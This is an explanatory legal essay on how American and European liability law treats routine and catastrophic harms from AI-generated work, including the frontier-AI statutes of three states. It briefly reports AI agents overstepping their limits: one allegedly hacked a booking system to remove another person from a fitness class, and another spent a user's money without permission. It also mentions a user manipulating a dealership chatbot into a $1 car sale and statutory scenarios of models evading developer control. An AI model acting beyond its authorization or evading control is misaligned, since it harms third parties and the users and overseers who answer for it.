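# How liability rules should treat catastrophic and routine harms from AI-generated work

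## What is at stake when AI-generated work causes harm

Liability rules for AI-generated work determine who must pay when that work injures a person, damages property or ruins a reputation. The work covers text, code, images, advice, designs and actions, whether or not a person directed the system that produced them. Most of the relevant law is tort law, which lets a person who suffers harm sue whoever caused it, and most of it predates computers. Lawyers and legislators disagree about whether tort law should work differently when the harm is enormous.

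Many of the harms so far are small. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist in the United States, sued Google over false statements its AI produced about him. In July 2026 Google lost its bid to end the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling requires Google to defend the suit but does not decide whether it owes Starbuck anything. His claim, that one company damaged one person's reputation, is a familiar kind, and courts have heard defamation cases for centuries.

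Suppose a contractor asks an AI system to write the software that runs the ventilation fans in a road tunnel. An engineer reads the code, tests it and installs it. A year later, a lorry catches fire in the tunnel and a smoke sensor fails. The code treats the dead sensor as a reading of clean air and shuts off the fans, and a hundred people die. The mistake may be no worse than the one Starbuck alleges. In both cases, a model produced something wrong and a company used it. The difference is the size of the loss, and the dispute is over how much that should matter.

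### Author, attribution and liability

When AI-generated work causes harm, people often treat three questions as one: who the work's author is, to whom the law attributes it, and who is liable for the harm. Authorship is the legal or professional status of having made a work, and it brings credit and sometimes rights such as copyright. Attribution is the factual and legal link between an output and the person or company responsible for it. Liability is the obligation to pay for the harm.

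Authorship, attribution and liability can fall on three different parties. Suppose an architect uses an AI design tool to draw a balcony and takes credit for the design. Her firm issues the drawings to the builder, so a court attributes the design to the firm. The balcony collapses and injures a tenant because the tool overstated the strength of a bracket. The company behind the tool knew about the error and hid it, and no reasonable check by the firm would have caught it. If the tenant has to prove that somebody was careless, the toolmaker may have to pay. The architect and her firm owe the tenant no damages, even though she is the author and the firm answers for the drawings.

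Courts have already decided attribution disputes of this kind. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a Munich court treated AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates in response to searches, as Google's own words and held the company liable for false claims in them. The summaries had wrongly linked two local publishers to scams. Google is contesting the decision, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot falsely told a grieving customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether or not it came from a chatbot, according to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report on harms from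 AI agents. A company can be held responsible for a sentence in this way without being its author under copyright law.

Harm is harder to attribute when several companies stand between the model and the victim. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds it into a service, and the user gives it a task. Sometimes one company is both developer and deployer, as OpenAI was when its agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his permission. In another of the cases Haykel collects, a Chevrolet dealership had deployed a customer-service chatbot that ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT, and a user manipulated it into agreeing to sell a car worth about $70,000 for $1. The user was the one behaving badly, the dealership had barely customised the system, and OpenAI had no part in selling cars.

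Agents, meaning AI systems that act on computers as well as produce text, make the division of responsibility more contentious. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. It is doubtful that the user's request authorized hacking. Axios adds a fourth party that could be responsible, the cloud company that hosts the model, and notes that openly available models make responsibility even harder to divide. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though hosts and deployers may deserve a share when their choices contributed to the harm.

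### What liability is for

Tort liability aims to compensate victims and deter harm. Compensation moves the cost of an injury from the victim to the party responsible for it. Deterrence works because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to look for dangers and fix them before release. The two usually occur together, but an insurance fund can compensate victims without making anyone more careful, and a fine can deter a company even if victims receive none of the money.

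Negligence is the ordinary basis for a claim. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the harm. In the tunnel case, the parties would argue about what tests the engineer ran, what warnings the developer gave, and whether a careful person would have done more. Lior does not think the opacity of AI systems defeats such claims. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the event itself without examining the car's data.

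Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Courts apply the rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, that stay highly risky however carefully people carry them out. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely under current law to extend strict liability to AI makers, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence, which is difficult while what counts as reasonable care in AI development is unsettled.

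Product liability applies to makers and sellers whose defective products hurt people. It is often described as strict liability, although whether a product counts as defective can depend on whether its design was reasonable. Whether software or a chatbot's answer is a "product" is disputed, and courts in the United States have usually treated standalone code as a service.

A defendant who loses pays compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the victim's medical bills, lost earnings and, as far as money can, pain or injury to reputation. In cases of serious misconduct, an American court may add punitive damages beyond the victim's loss to punish the defendant and deter others. Compensatory damages rise with the harm, so under any of these rules a defendant pays more for a hundred deaths than for one. Anyone who wants the rule itself to depend on severity has to explain why that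 difference is not enough.

### Where enacted law draws the line at catastrophe

Three American states have written a definition of AI catastrophe into law. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. California's law is in force. The other two take effect on January 1, 2027, although some of the Illinois duties start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

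The threshold is the same in all three statutes, whose texts appear in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will contribute materially to either of two losses in a single incident: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damaged or lost. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. So 51 serious injuries cross the line without a single death, while exactly 50 deaths do not. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as lost property. (The $1 million property figure in some coverage of the Illinois signing, including Dougherty (2026),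 in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, is a mistake.)

Size is only half of the test. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
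- evading the control of its developer or user.

The tunnel fire probably fails this half of the definition. It killed a hundred people, about twice the number the statutes require, but the model didn't help with a weapon, commit anything resembling a crime or escape anyone's control, and an engineer reviewed its code before anyone used it. The statutes also require the deaths to come from a "single incident". If a medical chatbot gave the same bad advice to sixty patients in sixty homes and all of them died, a court could well see sixty incidents. Legislators wrote the definition around weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which overlap only partly with the set of very large harms.

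Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state House, argued at the signing that those dangers are no longer theoretical. He cited what he called the first "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an attack on a municipal water utility that used AI. Dougherty's account gives no casualty or damage figures for either event, so the examples support the claim that such harms can happen but don't show whether any has come near the threshold. That threshold is a legislative choice, and it varies between proposals. An earlier draft of SB 53, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, set it at more than 100 people, and bills that would tighten or limit liability set their own.

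None of the three laws makes a developer pay for a catastrophe. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", a wider category than catastrophe, which includes a loss of control that injures even one person.

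| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property loss | Same | Same |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
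| Highest penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Right to sue for people harmed | None created | Expressly none | Expressly none |

The penalties apply when a developer fails to meet disclosure, reporting or auditing requirements, or to follow its own framework. A developer that published its framework, followed it and reported on time would owe no such penalty even if its model had caused thousands of deaths. The penalty for a first violation would be at most $1 million, a thousandth of the $1 billion in property loss at which the definition begins to apply.

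Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. The New York and Illinois laws explicitly rule out a private right of action, which is the right of an injured person to sue over a violation. California's statute has no such provision, but it gives victims no claim either. It does let employees sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting dangers.

All three laws leave existing rights and remedies intact, so the families in the tunnel case could still bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim. New York's law also still lets developers argue that someone else was responsible. The California and New York legislatures addressed the standard of care only in preambles, which say that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". These findings impose no duty, though a plaintiff's lawyer could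 well quote them.

### Three sizes of loss

For liability, whether a defendant can pay for the losses matters more than the statutory threshold, which marks where special reporting duties begin.

Routine losses are those that courts and insurers handle every day, such as a single injury, defamed person or failed contract. Moffatt's airfare and Starbuck's reputation are examples. The damages are small relative to a large company's resources, and insurers can estimate the cost of frequent claims from past ones.

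Other losses are very large but still payable if the liable party is rich enough. If damages for each death in the tunnel were $10 million, a figure chosen for simple arithmetic, a hundred deaths would come to $1 billion. The richest developers could pay that. A company that only just qualifies as a large developer under the state laws, with revenue a little over $500 million, would owe about two years' revenue. The contractor that installed the code would almost certainly go bankrupt.

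Some harms would be too large for any company to pay for. If a model helped someone release a pathogen that killed a million people, damages at $10 million per death would be $10 trillion. At that scale every developer is judgment-proof, meaning that it would owe more than its assets and insurance could cover. Victims could not be fully compensated, and liability would also be a weaker deterrent. Suppose the chance of such a disaster is one in 10,000 each year. The expected harm is then $1 billion a year, but a developer worth $500 billion can lose only that amount, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year. A developer that considered only its legal exposure would have a twentieth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster.

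People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what the liability rules should be. One position is that the same rules of negligence and product liability should govern harms of every size, with more severe harms calling for more care and larger damages. A second is that developers should face stricter liability for catastrophes, paying even when they took reasonable care and perhaps paying more than the victims lost, because ordinary damages give them too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. A third would limit liability for catastrophes, either by shielding developers that meet safety conditions or by capping what they owe, on the ground that unlimited liability could drive away useful work and insurers without helping victims collect damages that no one can afford to pay.

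## How negligence law and the rules on dangerous activities weigh severity

American negligence law already requires more care when more is at stake, without a special statute. A company whose mistake could kill thousands of people must test its software more thoroughly than one whose mistake could lose a restaurant booking. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer from the research organisation RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) conclude that the general duty to take reasonable care applies to AI developers by default. It is much less certain how courts will apply that duty, because each state has its own tort law and juries with no technical training decide much of what counts as reasonable.

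Courts analyse a negligence claim in four steps: duty, breach, factual cause and proximate cause (a link between the breach and the injury that is close enough for the law to recognise). The size of the harm matters at every step, and sometimes it weakens the victims' case.

### Duty

The duty of care covers physical injury and property damage to anyone a company foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not that person is a customer. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine researchers who prompt a new model to write a computer worm to test its abilities. The worm escapes and damages millions of machines around the world. The developer may be liable to the machines' owners for careless containment, even though it had not released the model or sold them anything.

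A judge can end such a case early by ruling that the defendant owed no duty. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes do this because the liability would be "enormous" or "indeterminate". New York's highest court did so in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), after a 77-year-old tenant fell on the dark stairs of his building during the 1977 blackout. Consolidated Edison had been grossly negligent, but the court held that it owed him no duty on those stairs, because his landlord was the customer for the building's common areas and the court wanted to keep liability manageable. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court ruled that employers owe no duty to prevent workers from carrying COVID-19 home to their families. It accepted that such infections were foreseeable but feared the consequences of letting so many people sue.

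A developer whose model helped someone make a pathogen would very likely cite *Kuciemba*. The comparison is imperfect because the court worried about suits against every employer in California, while only a few companies train frontier models. Still, both decisions show that a harm can be so widespread that a court refuses to hear negligence claims it would have heard from a handful of victims.

Recovery in negligence also depends on the kind of loss. Under the economic loss rule, a person who loses money without suffering injury or property damage usually can't recover it. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied the rule to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. If an AI coding agent introduced an error that stopped card payments across the country for a day, shops might lose billions of dollars in sales. Most would have no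 negligence claim, although some might have rights under their contracts with payment companies.

The same rule affects routine harm. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer because its developer was careless. Existing negligence law gives the consumer no remedy, which he calls a "remedial black hole". He wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be torts or crimes if a person did them. This duty would help the defrauded consumer but probably not the shops, because a programmer who makes an honest coding error commits neither fraud nor theft.

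### Breach and the Hand formula

The severity of the possible harm bears directly on the next question, which is whether the defendant took reasonable care. The best-known statement of how it does so comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. The bargee, who was employed to look after the barge, had gone ashore the previous evening. If he had been on board, he could have called for help, and nearby tugs had the pumps to keep the barge afloat.

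In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. The court held that the company should have kept someone aboard during working hours, because the harbour was crowded, the January days were short and tugs were constantly moving barges.

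Suppose an AI developer can spend $5 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $200 billion loss from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The expected loss falls from $20 million to $10 million. That $10 million reduction is twice the safeguard's cost, so leaving it out is negligent. If the same $5 million would instead prevent 2,000 billing errors of $1,000 each, it would save $2 million, so leaving the safeguard out would not be negligent.

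The first example shows that the law does not ignore catastrophe, but the formula gives severity no weight beyond this multiplication. It treats a catastrophe as no worse than an equal expected loss made up of small errors. If the $5 million instead prevented 6,000 billing errors, it would save $6 million, and the developer would have to spend it. If the chance of the catastrophe and the reduction in that chance were each a tenth as large, the safeguard would be worth only $1 million, and the developer could lawfully skip it even though $200 billion would still be at risk.

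It also needs numbers that nobody has. In the catastrophe example, the $5 million is worth spending if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than 1 in 40,000. Insurers can count billing errors, but a court could not determine from any record of past disasters whether a safeguard reduced the risk by 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 200,000. Experts could disagree in good faith by a factor of ten, and the outcome would depend on which estimate the court accepted.

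Juries rarely do this arithmetic anyway. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. In the 1970s a jury found Ford negligent in the design of its Pinto car, even though Ford argued that an $11 part would have cost $137 million across all its cars and prevented only $49.5 million in losses from fires.

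*The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, a California Law Review article, argues that the jury was applying a better version of the test. Before comparing totals, a court should compare the largest burden on any one person with the largest expected loss to any one person. For the Pinto, that means comparing a few dollars on the price of a car with one driver's risk of burning to death. This version contradicts how American law schools have taught the formula for fifty years, but it explains verdicts that seem mistaken under the usual reading.

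This version could change the result for the billing errors. If the errors fell at random on five million customers, each customer would face an expected loss of 40 cents, and a safeguard costing $1 per customer would still look like poor value. But if they all fell on 4,000 people whose names the software misreads, each of those people would face an expected loss of $500, and it would be hard to defend leaving the fault in place to save everyone else a dollar. By contrast, when a catastrophic risk is spread evenly over the whole population, the $10 million benefit comes to about three cents for each of 330 million Americans. The case for the safeguard then depends on adding up very small individual stakes, which the article allows when no one person's burden or risk is far out of line with another's.

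In practice, courts rely heavily on industry custom when deciding whether a company was negligent. The RAND primer advises developers that skipping common precautions, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or securing a model's weights against theft, makes a finding of negligence more likely unless they do something comparably rigorous instead. But custom isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held that tugboat owners could be negligent for not carrying working radios even though most tugs had none. Courts' ability to find an industry's custom inadequate matters for frontier models because only a handful of competing companies set the custom.

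Sometimes no known precaution would make a model safe. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that negligence law cannot hold the developer liable in such cases, because courts ask whether the defendant carried out an activity carefully, not whether it should have carried it out at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a 2014 Pennsylvania decision, *Lance v. Wyeth*. The state's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. By the same reasoning, a developer could breach its duty simply by releasing a model. Ramakrishnan seems right that courts can reach this result, though he concedes that judges sometimes refuse to let a jury find a whole activity negligent. He found no AI developer that had defended a suit by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible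 to predict or prevent. A company that argued this about a model it chose to release would risk punitive damages.

The suits that American courts have begun to hear since 2024 mostly concern individual deaths and injuries. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the main claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her teenage son used the company's chatbot and killed himself. The defendants agreed to settle that case and four related ones in January 2026, so no jury decided whether they had been careless. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who also killed himself, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety evaluation into one week to release a model ahead of Google. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed. This is an ordinary dispute over whether a company skipped a precaution, and a court could handle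 it the same way if the alleged harm were a thousand deaths.

Ramakrishnan would make such cases easier to bring. If a chatbot urges a child to commit suicide, he argues, the jury should be free to infer carelessness from that fact alone, without expert evidence about the developer's procedures. The rule would depend on how badly the model behaved rather than on how many people it hurt. The tunnel-fan software might not qualify, because a competent human programmer could also make the mistake of treating a dead sensor as a sign of clean air.

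### Factual cause

A victim must also show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, not just that the model caused it. If the breach was skipping a round of testing, the victim must show that the tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it or withheld the model.

The $200 billion example shows how hard it can be to prove causation. The missing safeguard would have halved the risk, so if the disaster happens, the chance that the safeguard would have prevented it is exactly 50 percent. A civil plaintiff normally has to prove that the negligence more likely than not caused the harm, which means a probability above 50 percent. A developer could therefore be plainly negligent under the Hand formula and still escape liability, because no plaintiff could meet that standard.

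Courts can make causation easier to prove. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about a drug overdose, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident follows, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Courts have gone further when the normal burden of proof would defeat a whole class of plausible claims. In 1980 the California Supreme Court heard a case about women injured by DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy. The women couldn't identify which company had made the pills, so the court let them sue manufacturers according to market share. Ramakrishnan gives asbestos as the most important example in practice. Courts might well do the same after a disaster with thousands of victims, so the scale of the harm may help plaintiffs establish causation.

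Plaintiffs would still have to identify the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of what people asked it to do. If it publishes the model's weights, anyone can run a copy privately, and investigators may never learn which model a hacker used. As Ramakrishnan notes, this gives developers a perverse reason to publish the weights, even though that is the riskier form of release. Under a negligence rule, they must weigh that advantage against the greater chance that a jury will find the release careless.

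A 2025 California statute, Assembly Bill 316, bars defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the claim.

### Proximate cause and misuse by other people

Proximate cause limits liability to the kinds of harm that a careful person would have foreseen, and the amount of harm matters much less. In the winter of 1959, a badly moored ship broke loose on the Buffalo River, knocked another ship free, and drifted down to a drawbridge whose crew failed to raise it in time. The wreckage and ice dammed the river and flooded properties for miles upstream. In the *Kinsman* case (1964), a federal appeals court held that those responsible had to pay for the flooding, although nobody would have predicted damage on that scale. In a second decision four years later, it refused to compensate companies that had only lost money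 because ships couldn't get through. Under the first decision, a developer that could foresee a small cyberattack would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a large one of the same kind.

Many of the worst scenarios involve someone deliberately using a model to do harm. The RAND primer reports that most American courts will hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling another person's wrongdoing if that wrongdoing was reasonably foreseeable, while some require that it was especially easy to foresee. Developers have talked publicly for years about the risk that their models could help people build weapons or attack computer networks, and several have installed safeguards against it, which makes it harder for them to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. That argument is easier to make about a kind of disaster that has never happened before.

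The safety frameworks that California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish could become important evidence in negligence cases. A framework that describes how a model might help someone make a biological weapon shows that the developer had considered that risk. The framework could also help the developer's defence if the developer can show that it took every step described.

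Even foreseeable misuse doesn't always lead to liability. Car dealers have no duty to check that their customers hold driving licences, and some states have protected gun manufacturers from claims over shootings. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks it implausible that the developer should be liable merely because the model taught well. He also rejects the view, which he attributes to some people in the industry, that developers of general-purpose models should never be liable for misuse. Courts in different states will probably draw the line in different places, as they have with guns. If an attack caused a catastrophe across several states, victims could have good claims in some of them and none in others.

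### Abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability would remove the need to prove breach. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements, which courts often follow. A 1977 volume of the Restatement (Second) of Torts lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, none of which is decisive on its own.

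| Factor | How it applies to a frontier model |
|---|---|
| High degree of risk of some harm | Disputed, since much of the evidence comes from tests and forecasts |
| Likelihood that the harm will be great | Favours strict liability if the court accepts the catastrophic scenarios |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Depends on how well safeguards work |
| The activity is uncommon | True of training frontier models, much less true of using AI |
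| The activity is unsuited to its location | Little bearing on software that people can use anywhere |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Probably weighs against strict liability |

Under the Restatement's commentary, an activity can qualify as abnormally dangerous even if an accident is unlikely, provided the potential harm is great enough, as with a nuclear explosion. Someone arguing for strict liability could apply the same reasoning to a model able to help design a pathogen.

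The Restatement (Third), published in 2010, reduces the six factors to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Dropping the activity's value from the test helps plaintiffs. But common usage now rules out strict liability, when it used to be only one of the six factors.

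Supporters of strict liability focus on the danger that remains even when a developer is careful. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that AI qualifies for strict liability because its creators admit they don't know what it can do. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* makes a similar case, arguing that language models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and that their guardrails are bound to be imperfect. This is the right focus, because courts have refused strict liability where care would have been enough. In 1990 a federal appeals court declined to hold a chemical manufacturer strictly liable for a toxic spill in a Chicago rail yard. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that careful handling could have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it.

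Strict liability may fit the training of frontier models better than their release. Very few companies train these models, so the activity is uncommon, and a model that escaped during testing might resemble an escaped tiger. Release looks more like the sale of a dangerous product, and courts have generally refused to apply strict liability to sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to users. The Restatement gives guns as an example, attributing the danger to improper use rather than to the sale. Since most catastrophic misuse would follow a release, this is a serious obstacle for plaintiffs.

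The common usage test may also become an obstacle to strict liability. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread as more companies learn to build models that have them. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who predicted in April 2026 that openly available Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of his company's newest model within 18 months. If that happens, developers could argue that the activity has become common, even though the total danger has grown.

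A court could try to limit strict liability to particular dangerous capabilities, such as designing pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could maintain that boundary. He asks how a court should classify a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find flaws only in simple code. These models differ in how much harm they are likely to do, and a court that sorts them on that basis is already conducting much of the analysis that a negligence case requires. This is a good objection to relying on judges, but a legislature could still list the capabilities and accept that the edges would be arbitrary, much as state legislatures did when they chose 50 casualties as a threshold.

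Ryan Calo doubts that courts would impose strict liability on a technology they see as socially useful, a concern that matches the last of the six factors in the 1977 test. The 2010 test has no such factor, but judges who admire a technology can still find that careful developers make it safe enough, or that it is in common usage. Calo told Axios that negligence law can nonetheless push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. His prediction about strict liability seems sound for the near future, because courts have been reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Courts could change course quickly after a disaster in which the developer had followed every accepted precaution.

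Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity covers only the type of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), noise from blasting frightened a farmer's mink, and the mothers killed their young. The Washington Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because the risks that justify the rule are flying debris and violent shaking. If a court classed a model as abnormally dangerous because it could help make a pathogen, someone it defamed would still have to rely on ordinary law. Under existing doctrine, courts can therefore apply strict liability to a model's catastrophic harms and ordinary liability to its routine ones, without setting a threshold of deaths or dollars.

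### What victims can recover

For harms spread over a whole community, a state or city might sue for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as safe use of a road or river. The government can ask for the cost of fixing the problem. Axios reports that the dozen lawsuits against OpenAI include an allegation of "dangerous public nuisance". Private victims, however, can usually sue for public nuisance only if their injury differs in kind from the one the public suffered, so a disaster that affects more people in the same way can leave fewer of them able to bring a claim.

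Courts have also grown wary of applying public nuisance law to companies that make or sell lawful products. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. Ohio's supreme court ruled in 2024 that the state's product liability statute barred similar claims against pharmacy chains. An AI developer would argue that it had also supplied a lawful product that other people misused.

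State statutes determine what relatives can recover when a victim dies. Many base damages mainly on the income and support that survivors have lost, with varying allowances for grief and lost companionship. A defendant may therefore owe little for the death of a retired person with no dependants, and if a disaster kills an entire family, few relatives may be left who qualify to sue. The US Department of Transportation uses a value of about $13 million per life when it judges whether safety measures are worth their cost. If damages came to $3 million per death, a developer that considered only its liability would spend less than a quarter of what the department's figure would justify to prevent each death. A jury can consider the full loss of life when deciding whether the developer was careless, but the damages it then awards may be much lower than the value of that loss.

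Punitive damages could make up some of the difference, but they generally require malice or reckless indifference to other people's safety. A company might have to pay them if it knowingly released a dangerous model, but not if it made an honest mistake, however many people died.

The US Constitution limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle a claim against a customer, exposing him to a judgment far larger than his policy covered. He and his wife won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court struck down the punitive award, saying that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process, and that where compensation is already substantial, an equal amount may be the most the Constitution allows. It also told courts to compare punitive awards with the civil penalties for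 similar misconduct. An AI developer contesting a punitive award would surely point out that the maximum penalty for a first violation of the new state laws is $1 million.

The lower ratio is more likely for a catastrophe. If the families in the tunnel case won $1 billion in compensation, punitive damages at nine times that amount would be $9 billion, but a court could well limit them to $1 billion. The Supreme Court chose a one-to-one limit in the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill case in 2008, cutting a $2.5 billion punitive award to about $500 million. That decision rested on maritime law, not the Constitution, but it shows how the court thinks about very large awards.

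The ratio causes a different problem when a small incident reveals a much larger danger. Suppose a reckless developer's model helps an attacker shut down one hospital's computers, at a cost of $1 million, and investigators find that the same flaw carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $200 billion loss, an expected harm of $20 million. At nine to one, the hospital could collect at most $9 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court has sometimes allowed higher ratios when the defendant's conduct could have hurt the plaintiff far more than it did. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all of the $200 billion loss would have fallen on people other than the hospital.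 Weil's proposal to charge developers for such unrealised risks through punitive damages would have to overcome both that ruling and the ratio. Both are constitutional limits, so a state legislature could not repeal them.

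## How product liability law applies to AI output in the United States and Europe

Product liability lets an injured person sue over the condition of a product without proving how its maker behaved. Someone cut by an exploding bottle doesn't need to find out which worker at the bottling plant made a mistake. This should help victims of AI systems, since few of them could reconstruct how a developer trained and tested a model. But they must first persuade a court that the system is a product and that it was defective.

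### Three kinds of defect in one bad answer

In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). No court has tested the allegation, so the example that follows is simpler and hypothetical. A chatbot tells a user to stop an anti-seizure drug over two weeks, when a neurologist would have taken several months. The user follows the advice, has a seizure and fractures her skull.

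The Restatement (Third) volume on product liability, published in 1998, divides defects into manufacturing, design and warning defects. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. The maker is liable for such a defect even if it took all possible care. Software rarely has manufacturing defects because every copy is the same, though a company might load a corrupted copy of a model or an old version that lacks the safety filter. An injured user could also argue that an answer was a manufacturing defect because it broke the developer's published rules for the model's behaviour. The developer would reply that it designed a system that gives bad answers at some low rate, and that this was one of them. A court would probably then treat the case as one about design.

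Courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided enough harm to justify its cost. Suppose a million people a year ask a chatbot how to stop taking a drug that must be tapered, and one in 10,000 gets a dangerous schedule. If a tenth of those 100 people suffer injuries costing $500,000 each, the yearly harm is $5 million. A filter that costs $1 million a year and catches 80 percent of the dangerous schedules would prevent $4 million of harm, so a chatbot without it looks defective. But the filter might also block correct schedules. If that led twelve people a year to stop abruptly instead of tapering safely, and they suffered the same injuries, the filter would cause $6 million of harm, more than the $4 million it prevented.

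This test is close to the Hand formula for negligence and gives severity the same weight. The main difference can be who must prove the risks and benefits. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Most of the suits against OpenAI are in California, where this rule would spare families from having to propose a safer chatbot design.

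*Barker* also allows plaintiffs to use the consumer expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. The developer's overall error rate matters much less under this test. A jury could find that users, though they know chatbots make mistakes, don't expect to end up in hospital after following a confident, detailed schedule for stopping a medicine. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court limited the test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Few people have settled expectations about whether a model should detect that forty harmless-looking chemistry questions could together help someone make a weapon. The test therefore suits bad advice to one patient better than it suits most of the catastrophes that legislators worry about. For those, juries would have to use the risk-utility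 test, which relies on uncertain probabilities.

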